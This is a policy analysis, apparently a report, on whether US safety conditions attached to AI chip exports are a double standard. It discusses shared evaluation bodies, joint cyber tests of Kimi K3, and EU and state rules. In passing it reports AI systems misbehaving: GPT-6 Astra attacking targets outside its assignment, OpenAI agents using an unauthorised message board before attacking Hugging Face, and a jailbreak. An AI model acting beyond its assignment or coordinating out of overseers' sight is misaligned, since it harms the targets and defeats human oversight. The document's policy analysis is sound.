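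Officials' power to raise the threshold poses a similar problem. If a later administration raised the American threshold to 10^27 while Malaysia's stayed at 10^26, Malaysian developers would face a stricter rule under an agreement meant to treat both countries equally. The clause could prevent this by tying Malaysia's threshold to the American one.

If an administration lost interest in enforcing the bill, state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports could still sue developers for violations. They would have to wait while the federal government pursued its own case, but could continue if that case ended without a ruling on the merits. However, the bill would weaken another safeguard by overriding state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's later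 outline would leave stricter state laws in force, so a foreign partner could still rely on them if federal enforcement weakened.

Support from both parties would also make repeal less likely. The *FRONTIER Act* has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, 2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks large AI developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But such agreement is easier to find before a bill imposes costs.

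The summary describes no role for foreign governments, so although the Act would give Washington something to offer, the president would still have to negotiate the agreement, arrange for incident reports to reach the partner country, and persuade the Commerce Department to link chip licences to it.

The start date would also need care. Large developers would have at least a year after the Act became law to publish their frameworks, and licensed assessments of the largest companies could begin even later. If Malaysia's duty started on the day the president signed the Act, Malaysian developers would have to test their models at least a year before American developers had to.

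## Would shared evaluation bodies answer the charge?

If the United States and Malaysia both required developers to test frontier models, each government would still have to trust the other's results. American officials might doubt that a Malaysian laboratory's tests were hard enough, and Malaysian officials might suspect the American government of going easy on a favoured company. A shared evaluation body, which tests models from several countries under common procedures, would let both governments rely on the same testers. It would also make cheating harder, because developers could no longer choose their own test questions.

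A shared evaluation body would answer the charge of a double standard only if American models had to undergo the same tests as the recipient country's models, on the same terms. No international body can yet require this. The American and British institutes test American models because the developers let them, and in September 2026 the White House asked two developers to make the British institute wait.

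### From access to consequences

A shared body would have to take each model through five steps:

1. The developer gives the testers access. They might use the model over the internet while it stays on the developer's servers, or receive a copy of its weights. They also need a version with its safeguards switched off, since a refusal would hide what the model could do for someone who got around them.
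2. The testers run tests that the member countries have agreed on, for instance of whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen.
3. They protect secrets. Developers fear that someone will steal their weights, and some test questions would be useful to an attacker. Developers who saw the questions could also train their models on the answers.
4. They report what they found to the developer and the member governments, and publish whatever is safe to publish.
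5. Someone acts on the result, perhaps by delaying the release until the developer repairs a safeguard.

Unequal treatment at any step can distort the outcome. Suppose an American model and a Malaysian one each have a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on any attempt. The testers give the American model 10 attempts and the Malaysian one 100. The chance of at least one success is then:

American model: 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

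Malaysian model: 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%

The body would almost certainly flag the Malaysian model and would probably pass the American one, though they are equally dangerous. Both companies could truthfully say they had taken the same test.

### The international network

The closest thing to a shared body is a group of government institutes that formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

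The network mostly works on testing methods. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), summarises the guide, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. A separate paper by the Canadian institute argues for openness about methods but would keep sensitive details secret, such as test data on weapons or ways around safeguards. A shared body would need rules like these, but the network's guide is only advice.

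Its members have also tested AI agents together on public benchmarks, in a joint exercise published in July 2025. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity. UK AISI said the main aim was to understand problems of method rather than to judge the models, because earlier exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also lists Japan as a leader of the exercise.

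Singapore's role is encouraging for a shared body. It is one of the five countries whose chip buyers need a licence under the November rule, so a recipient can evidently help run the tests as well as take them. But the other four, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, do not belong to the network, and neither does the United Arab Emirates.

Washington openly takes part to promote its own interests. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American member, CAISI, wants practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". Most governments send delegates abroad to promote national interests, but that role would be awkward for testers whose findings could cause a Malaysian company to lose access to chips.

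### A joint test of a Chinese model

CAISI's predecessor and AISI published a joint evaluation of an American model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests of the model's hacking ability.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, and the model tries to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest openly available model at hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

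In the second, called "The Last Ones", a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders, so finishing the exercise does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

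The institutes seem to have treated the American models fairly strictly when testing capability, switching off their safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores. But they reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had failed to stop it from attempting the attacks, and gave no matching result for American safeguards, noting only that the public versions of the American models have them. After the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, a Chinese reader could fairly ask how well the American safeguards would have done.

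The assessment also carried no automatic consequences. The institutes published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights, and neither institute had the power to stop the release.

### Access by consent

AISI tested several American models in 2026, but it depends on the developers' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models and that only legislation could change this. CAISI's agreements are voluntary too, and *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the administration disclosed neither their terms nor what controls might follow a bad result.

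Voluntary access can still produce unwelcome findings. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. But AISI reported the result on 28 September, after OpenAI had begun releasing the model, and could not have held the release back.

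Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September but did not give AISI access to it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An administration official told Politico that the White House did this "because they're American companies". The official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to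 withhold models from UK agency*.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was confident about future access but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

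The White House asked to go before Britain, not to exclude it. A shared body could accept that if the wait had a fixed limit and every country could claim the same right. But if Malaysia made an American inspector wait until its own officials had finished with a model because it came from a Malaysian company, Washington would probably treat the delay as a breach of the licence. Even Britain, a close ally with more testing experience than almost anyone, had to wait for a decision in Washington, so Malaysia could hardly rely on goodwill for equal access.

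### Promises made in the autumn

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered evaluators deeper access than pre-release testing provides. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An embedded evaluator might have seen OpenAI's agents using their unauthorised message board in May, weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

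A company can withdraw its pledges, and Washington could also keep foreign evaluators out. The June order against Anthropic covered even the company's own foreign employees, so it would presumably have shut out a British or Malaysian evaluator too.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September, asks for more than it would compel. It calls for mandatory tests and incident reports, and asks companies to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Members of the United Nations should "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability.

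The call does not specify who would make the tests mandatory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call is not binding, creates no agency and includes no capability thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

The signatories include Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which both receive American chips under licence rules. So at least some recipients want independent tests, provided the tests come with common standards and help for countries that lack experts. This is evidence that recipients do not object to safety conditions as such.

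At a meeting on 9 November, France got some of the companies to back a similar text, the Paris Call. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six states and ten AI companies signed it, and that the companies agreed to permit some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, while Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, though the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting by video, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

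Results that are safe to publish would go into a public directory, which could let Malaysia see how American models did on the same tests as its own models. But the French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

### Rasser's review agency

Rasser proposes that Congress build a review agency around CAISI, with powers based on law rather than goodwill. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, it could carry out an emergency review in 72 hours and order a temporary remedy. The order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within the next 30 days.

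The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might call for a fix and some monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people with bad intentions, the developer might have to limit access and keep better logs. The agency would save temporary restrictions and emergency orders for more dangerous capabilities and acute threats. Courts could review the agency's actions.

Rasser admits that CAISI isn't ready for this. It has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what he says its British counterpart spends. The commerce secretary can also dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser would give them fixed, staggered terms, and he cites proposals for annual funding of $84 million to $100 million.

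Allies would take part through mutual recognition, under which each country accepts the others' security evaluations. If Japan had evaluated a Japanese model, its developer would not have to repeat the evaluation in the United States. Rasser would begin with the ten members of the existing network and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Common test standards would follow, and he treats agreement on export controls as a distant goal.

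The domestic half of this plan would largely answer the charge, because it would legally require American developers to submit their models. The allied half is less convincing because countries would recognise each other's evaluations before agreeing on standards, so they may accept quite different tests. A country with no testing institute, which may be Malaysia's position, would also have no evaluations for others to recognise.

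Fixed terms would make the agency's leaders more independent of the president, but would not give foreigners any say. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, as is the bureau that grants chip licences. Unless Congress separated the two, a Malaysian developer that failed an evaluation could reasonably wonder whether it failed more because of trade than because of its model.

### Fair tests can have unfair results

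A secret test can still be fair. Examiners hide their questions from every candidate, and a shared body would have to do the same with questions about weapons or hacking. But under the classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409, one government writes the questions, marks the answers and keeps both secret. If Washington told a Malaysian company that its model had failed, neither the company nor its government could check whether American models had faced the same questions or the same pass mark.

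A shared body could publish its methods and some sample questions, and let cleared experts from several countries see the rest. Those experts could then confirm that the body had used the same questions and pass mark for everyone. Washington might resist, because such a test could reveal weaknesses that its intelligence agencies know about. In that case it should keep the classified test for itself and use a different one for chip licences.

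Equal testing would also achieve little if only the recipients faced consequences for failing. Suppose a chip export licence barred models that averaged more than 15 steps in "The Last Ones". A Malaysian model with Kimi K3's score of 17 would fail, and its developer could lose its chips. The strongest American models averaged 28.5, but their developers would keep their chips because they need no export licence to buy them at home.

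Washington could reply that the American models have safeguards in their public versions and that their developers keep the weights private. Those differences are relevant, but then the licence should cover safeguards and control of the weights, and the body should test both for American models too. An American model that failed would need to face a comparable consequence, such as a delayed release.

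Recipients would also want a say in setting the pass mark. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the three European members hold eight of the network's ten places. If Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil all joined, those eight would still make up a majority of the fourteen members. A body that decided by simple majority could therefore set a pass mark that every new recipient opposed. It could avoid this by also requiring a majority of recipients.

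A government that can't judge the evidence gains less from having a vote. The existing institutes could help with this at fairly low cost. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes already use. Malaysian staff could train on it and join evaluations of American models before Malaysia had any frontier developers. Testing would then start with the countries that train the models, and Malaysia would learn how the body worked before any of its companies depended on the result.

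### American, allied or universal?

The main choice is between a body the United States runs, one it shares with allies, and one open to every state. The table compares how each would probably work.

| | American-run | Allied | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closest proposal** | Rasser's agency | Rasser's mutual recognition, starting from the existing network | The institution in the Norwegian and Finnish call |
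| **Access to American models** | Strong, if Congress requires it | By consent, unless American law requires it | Weak while Washington opposes it |
| **Independence from Washington** | Low | Moderate, but allies rely on American models | Potentially high, depending on votes and funding |
| **Consequence of a bad result** | Orders at home and chip licences abroad | Whatever each member's law allows | None until states agree on one |

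An American agency would be the easiest to make effective, because Congress could give it access to developers' models and the power to impose penalties in one statute. But the country receiving the demand would have the least reason to believe its results. Publishing the findings on American models and letting foreign observers attend the tests would help.

A universal body, by contrast, would start without the United States, the country whose models most need testing, because the Trump administration rejects global governance. China does not oppose oversight within the United Nations, and The Irish Times reports that Singapore's foreign minister suggested considering a UN convention on AI safeguards.

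Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency. If it copied that agency's unequal inspections, it would invite the same complaint it was meant to answer. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while American and European authorities could act against developers now under existing laws.

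The allied design looks the most promising of the three, though not in the near term. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, judges a grand agreement between the United States and Europe unfeasible for now and a club of democracies possible later. Cybersecurity offers a smaller opening. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Washington and Brussels have committed to pursuing mutual recognition in that area.

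Congress could make the allied design much stronger by requiring any American developer that had to submit a model to CAISI to give another member's institute the same access, after a short, fixed wait for the American review. The White House could still have the model reviewed at home first, but it could not keep Britain waiting indefinitely. A country that bought American chips and joined the body would get results from testers who did not all work for the United States.

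A shared evaluation body would still have no authority over a developer in a country that had not joined. That developer could train a frontier model without showing it to any member, then sell access to customers in every member country.

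## Would duties on developers, wherever they train, answer the charge?

The European Union requires any company that sells one of the most capable AI models there to test it and report serious incidents, even if the company's home country has not joined any international agreement. This is a developer-level duty, an obligation that falls on the company that trains a model, whatever its nationality or location.

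If Washington imposed such a duty on every developer it could legally reach, including American companies, no government would have to accept a rule that another refuses. The critics' premise that Washington spares its own developers would be false. But a government can regulate a company only if it has a legal basis for jurisdiction over it, and the basis it chooses determines which companies the duty does not cover.

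### Three legal hooks

Lawyers call a government's basis for regulating a company a hook. The company may sell in the country, be based there, or use chips that the country controls.

Sale into a market is the most familiar basis for regulating developers wherever they train. California bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight pens, even if the farmer is in Iowa, and in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court rejected the industry's challenge. A ban on selling untested models would likewise govern how a company makes its product, but a company could avoid it by selling elsewhere. It also would not cover a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use.

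A government can also regulate companies based in its territory, including what they do abroad. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that their foreign competitors could still pay bribes, so the United States pressed other rich countries to pass similar laws. They agreed to do so in a convention signed in 1997. The demand was not a double standard, because the United States had bound its own companies first, but it took twenty years to succeed. In the meantime, the American law did little to stop foreign companies from paying bribes abroad.

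Control over chips would let the United States reach a Malaysian company that trains in Malaysia and sells only there. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a change of use can already trigger a new authorisation for installed chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security could treat a training run above 10^26 operations as such a change. The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further by controlling some foreign developers' model weights, but the November 2026 rule removed that control, according to Holland & Knight.

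A duty written into chip export licences would not apply to the companies that train the most capable models, because American developers need no export licence to use chips at home.

### Europe's rule for every seller

The EU's AI Act relies on sale into a market. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. (A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and offers it under its own name.)

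The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations and can change the threshold, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes as under review.

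The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so smaller developers would reach it much sooner. A company with 5,000 H100 chips would need about 58 days to reach it, compared with about 580 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

A company with such a model must notify the Commission. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, adds four duties:

- evaluate the model by standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave
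- assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the tests and incident reports missing from Washington's published export rules. But it sets no number of days for reporting an incident, so a slow developer has more room to argue that it reported in time than it would under a 72-hour rule.

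The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

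The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed. No general federal law requires these American companies to answer such questions at home.

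The Act isn't perfectly neutral about where a company comes from. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. This small burden is reasonable because regulators need someone in the EU to answer for the company.

The EU AI Act's treatment of unreleased models is a bigger problem. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the duties to some internal use, for example when a model is essential to a service the company provides others. But the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack probably fell outside the duties.

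Enforcement also depends on a small staff. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and others have also complained that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results.

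Even with these weaknesses, the Act removes part of the commercial complaint about unequal testing. If Washington required a Malaysian company to test its model, the company could not say that American competitors selling in Europe had no such duty. But the Act does little for Washington's standing to demand commitments abroad, because Brussels imposed the duty.

### How far state laws reach

State laws in California, New York and Illinois also apply to developers from elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws cover any developer whose models users in those states can access, which effectively means every major frontier developer in the world. California's law covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.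 That definition depends on who trained the model, so an American company can't escape it by training in Malaysia.

Crowell & Moring's interpretation is that a Chinese company that lets Californians download a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has the same basic duties as an American one. More foreign developers may soon have these duties. The firm cites a projection that about 30 models will have passed that threshold by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

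Making a foreign company comply is harder. Wilson Sonsini explains that the attorney general enforces the law in all three states, and that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under these laws. If a Malaysian developer had no office or assets in the United States, California could win a penalty and never collect it, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines. The laws therefore put pressure mainly on companies that want to keep doing business in America.

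Illinois has gone furthest in checking what developers claim. Its SB 315, now law, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only US AI law that requires outside audits. Audits could be particularly useful for checking foreign developers, because an auditor hired by a company in Kuala Lumpur can look inside it more easily than an official in Illinois can.

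### Three developers above the same threshold

Suppose three companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on American-designed chips. The first is an American company training in Texas, the second is an American company training in Malaysia, and the third is a Malaysian company also training in Malaysia. Each has annual revenue above $500 million and offers its model in California.

The law firms read California's law as imposing the same duties on all three. Each must publish a safety framework, report incidents, and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

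The federal government treats them differently only in requiring the Malaysian company to have a licence for chips. If that company stopped offering its model in the United States, California's duties would no longer apply to it, but it would still need the licence.

Suppose the Commerce Department adds a safety duty to its chip licences. Any developer that uses licensed chips to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to test it for dangerous capabilities before release or extensive internal use, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The wording doesn't mention nationality, but which developers it covers in practice depends on who needs a licence.

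| | American company in Texas | American company in Malaysia | Malaysian company in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip licence today** | Not needed | Not needed if the supplier reports monthly | Needed |
| **Federal safety duty today** | None | None | None in the published rules |
| **California's duties today** | Apply | Apply | Apply while it offers the model there |
| **Licence duty, with the American exemption kept** | None | None | Test and report |
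| **Licence duty, with the exemption removed** | None | Test and report | Test and report |
| **Licence duty, exemption removed, plus a matching federal law** | Test and report | Test and report | Test and report |

Only the last row treats the three alike. Removing the exemption without passing the law would create a new inequality, based on where companies train instead of their nationality. If testing cost $20 million a year, the American company in Malaysia could save that money by moving its training to Texas. Malaysia would lose the business, and the company could release the same model untested.

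The federal law is the harder part to get. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December panel with a Utah legislator, a privacy advocate and the head of a technology trade association. The legislator doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and the privacy advocate did not expect one to be enacted by then. The trade association's head expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

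Commerce would also have to make the licence's duty reach the developer, which often rents its chips from someone else. The November rule already requires suppliers to ask how a data centre checks its customers. Katten advises data centre owners and their lenders to obtain statements about what customers will train, and to write rights of audit, suspension and termination into their contracts. The same contracts could include a safety duty. If the developer refused to run the tests, the data centre would have to stop serving it or risk losing its own supply of chips.

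Data-centre operators would not always know that a customer had crossed the threshold. If the Malaysian company divided its run equally among three operators, each would run about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold. Only the developer would know the total, so the rule should require the developer to declare it and penalise false declarations. The declaration should also count operations on unlicensed chips, or a developer could finish each run on Chinese hardware.

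### Promises, exemptions and other chips

A uniform duty would not answer the charge if companies could choose whether to accept it. The White House Accord asks all frontier developers for the same things, but it binds none of them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but the duties behind it, set out in the AI Act, are binding. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it meets those duties, and under Article 55 a company that stays out must show this in some other adequate way. Meta has not signed the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), although it did sign the Accord. It can leave the Accord but must still obey the AI Act. Washington could likewise keep the Accord as a guide to good practice once a statute made the underlying duty binding.

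The exemption for companies with American headquarters is easier to fix. Commerce could keep exempting them from licensing on condition that they accept the safety duty, since an American parent company may be a reason to worry less about smuggling but doesn't make a model less dangerous. Suppliers could attach the developer's signed acceptance of the tests to their monthly reports. The November rule's limit on renting chips to Chinese companies has no such exemption for American-run data centres abroad, so the Bureau evidently can write a chip control that covers American companies.

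A developer that trains on other chips is harder to reach, although the chip controls extend well beyond Nvidia's products. Holland & Knight describe a worldwide licence requirement on certain advanced chips that applies when factories and packaging companies transfer them for a designer the Bureau has not approved or authorised. Designers can't qualify as authorised if they are based outside Taiwan and a list of favoured countries that omits even Israel. So a Malaysian company could not easily avoid a licence by designing its own chip and having a Taiwanese factory make it.

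The controls have much less practical force over chips that a Chinese company designs and makes in China. If the Malaysian company trained on those chips, Washington would need another legal basis for regulating it. A federal ban on offering untested frontier models to American customers would cover the company whatever chips it used, as the EU's rule does in Europe. A company that used Chinese chips and also stayed out of both markets would escape all of these duties, but it would have worse hardware and fewer customers. Those drawbacks might deter a business but probably not a government-backed laboratory.

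Tying the duty to chips also has a legal weakness. The Bureau's authority over remote access is already in doubt, as WilmerHale points out, and a testing duty would be even further removed from the export of hardware. A court could reasonably ask how testing a model on pathogens relates to exporting a chip. Commerce might answer that export law allows controls for foreign policy as well as national security reasons, but it would be safer for Congress to authorise the duty expressly in the same law that imposed it on American developers.

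### Foreign rules for a country's own companies

Even a rule that bound all three developers equally would let American officials regulate a Malaysian company in Malaysia. A Malaysian minister could object to an American penalty in the same terms President Trump used about a European one. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law.

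The EU can reply that it regulates only what companies sell to Europeans, and that Google is free to leave. Washington could defend a rule based on sales the same way. A duty attached to chips is harder to defend, because it would cover a model that a Malaysian company trained in Malaysia for Malaysian customers. Washington would have to argue that such a model could harm people elsewhere. That argument is sound, because several American models did so in 2026, but it would be convincing only if Washington regulated those models too.

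Washington could reduce the intrusion by letting Malaysia enforce the duty. If Malaysian law required equivalent tests and reports, Washington could accept compliance with that law as satisfying the licence, and the company would answer to its own government. The American condition would apply only where no such law existed or nobody enforced it. The United States accepted a similar arrangement after it lost the *US–Shrimp* case.

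Evidence that a developer had met the European duties could also satisfy the licence. American and Malaysian companies that sell in Europe need that evidence anyway, so they would not have to pay for a second set of tests. The Commerce Department would also not be writing the standard alone, which might reassure a government that distrusts American motives, although Malaysia has no vote on the European rules either.
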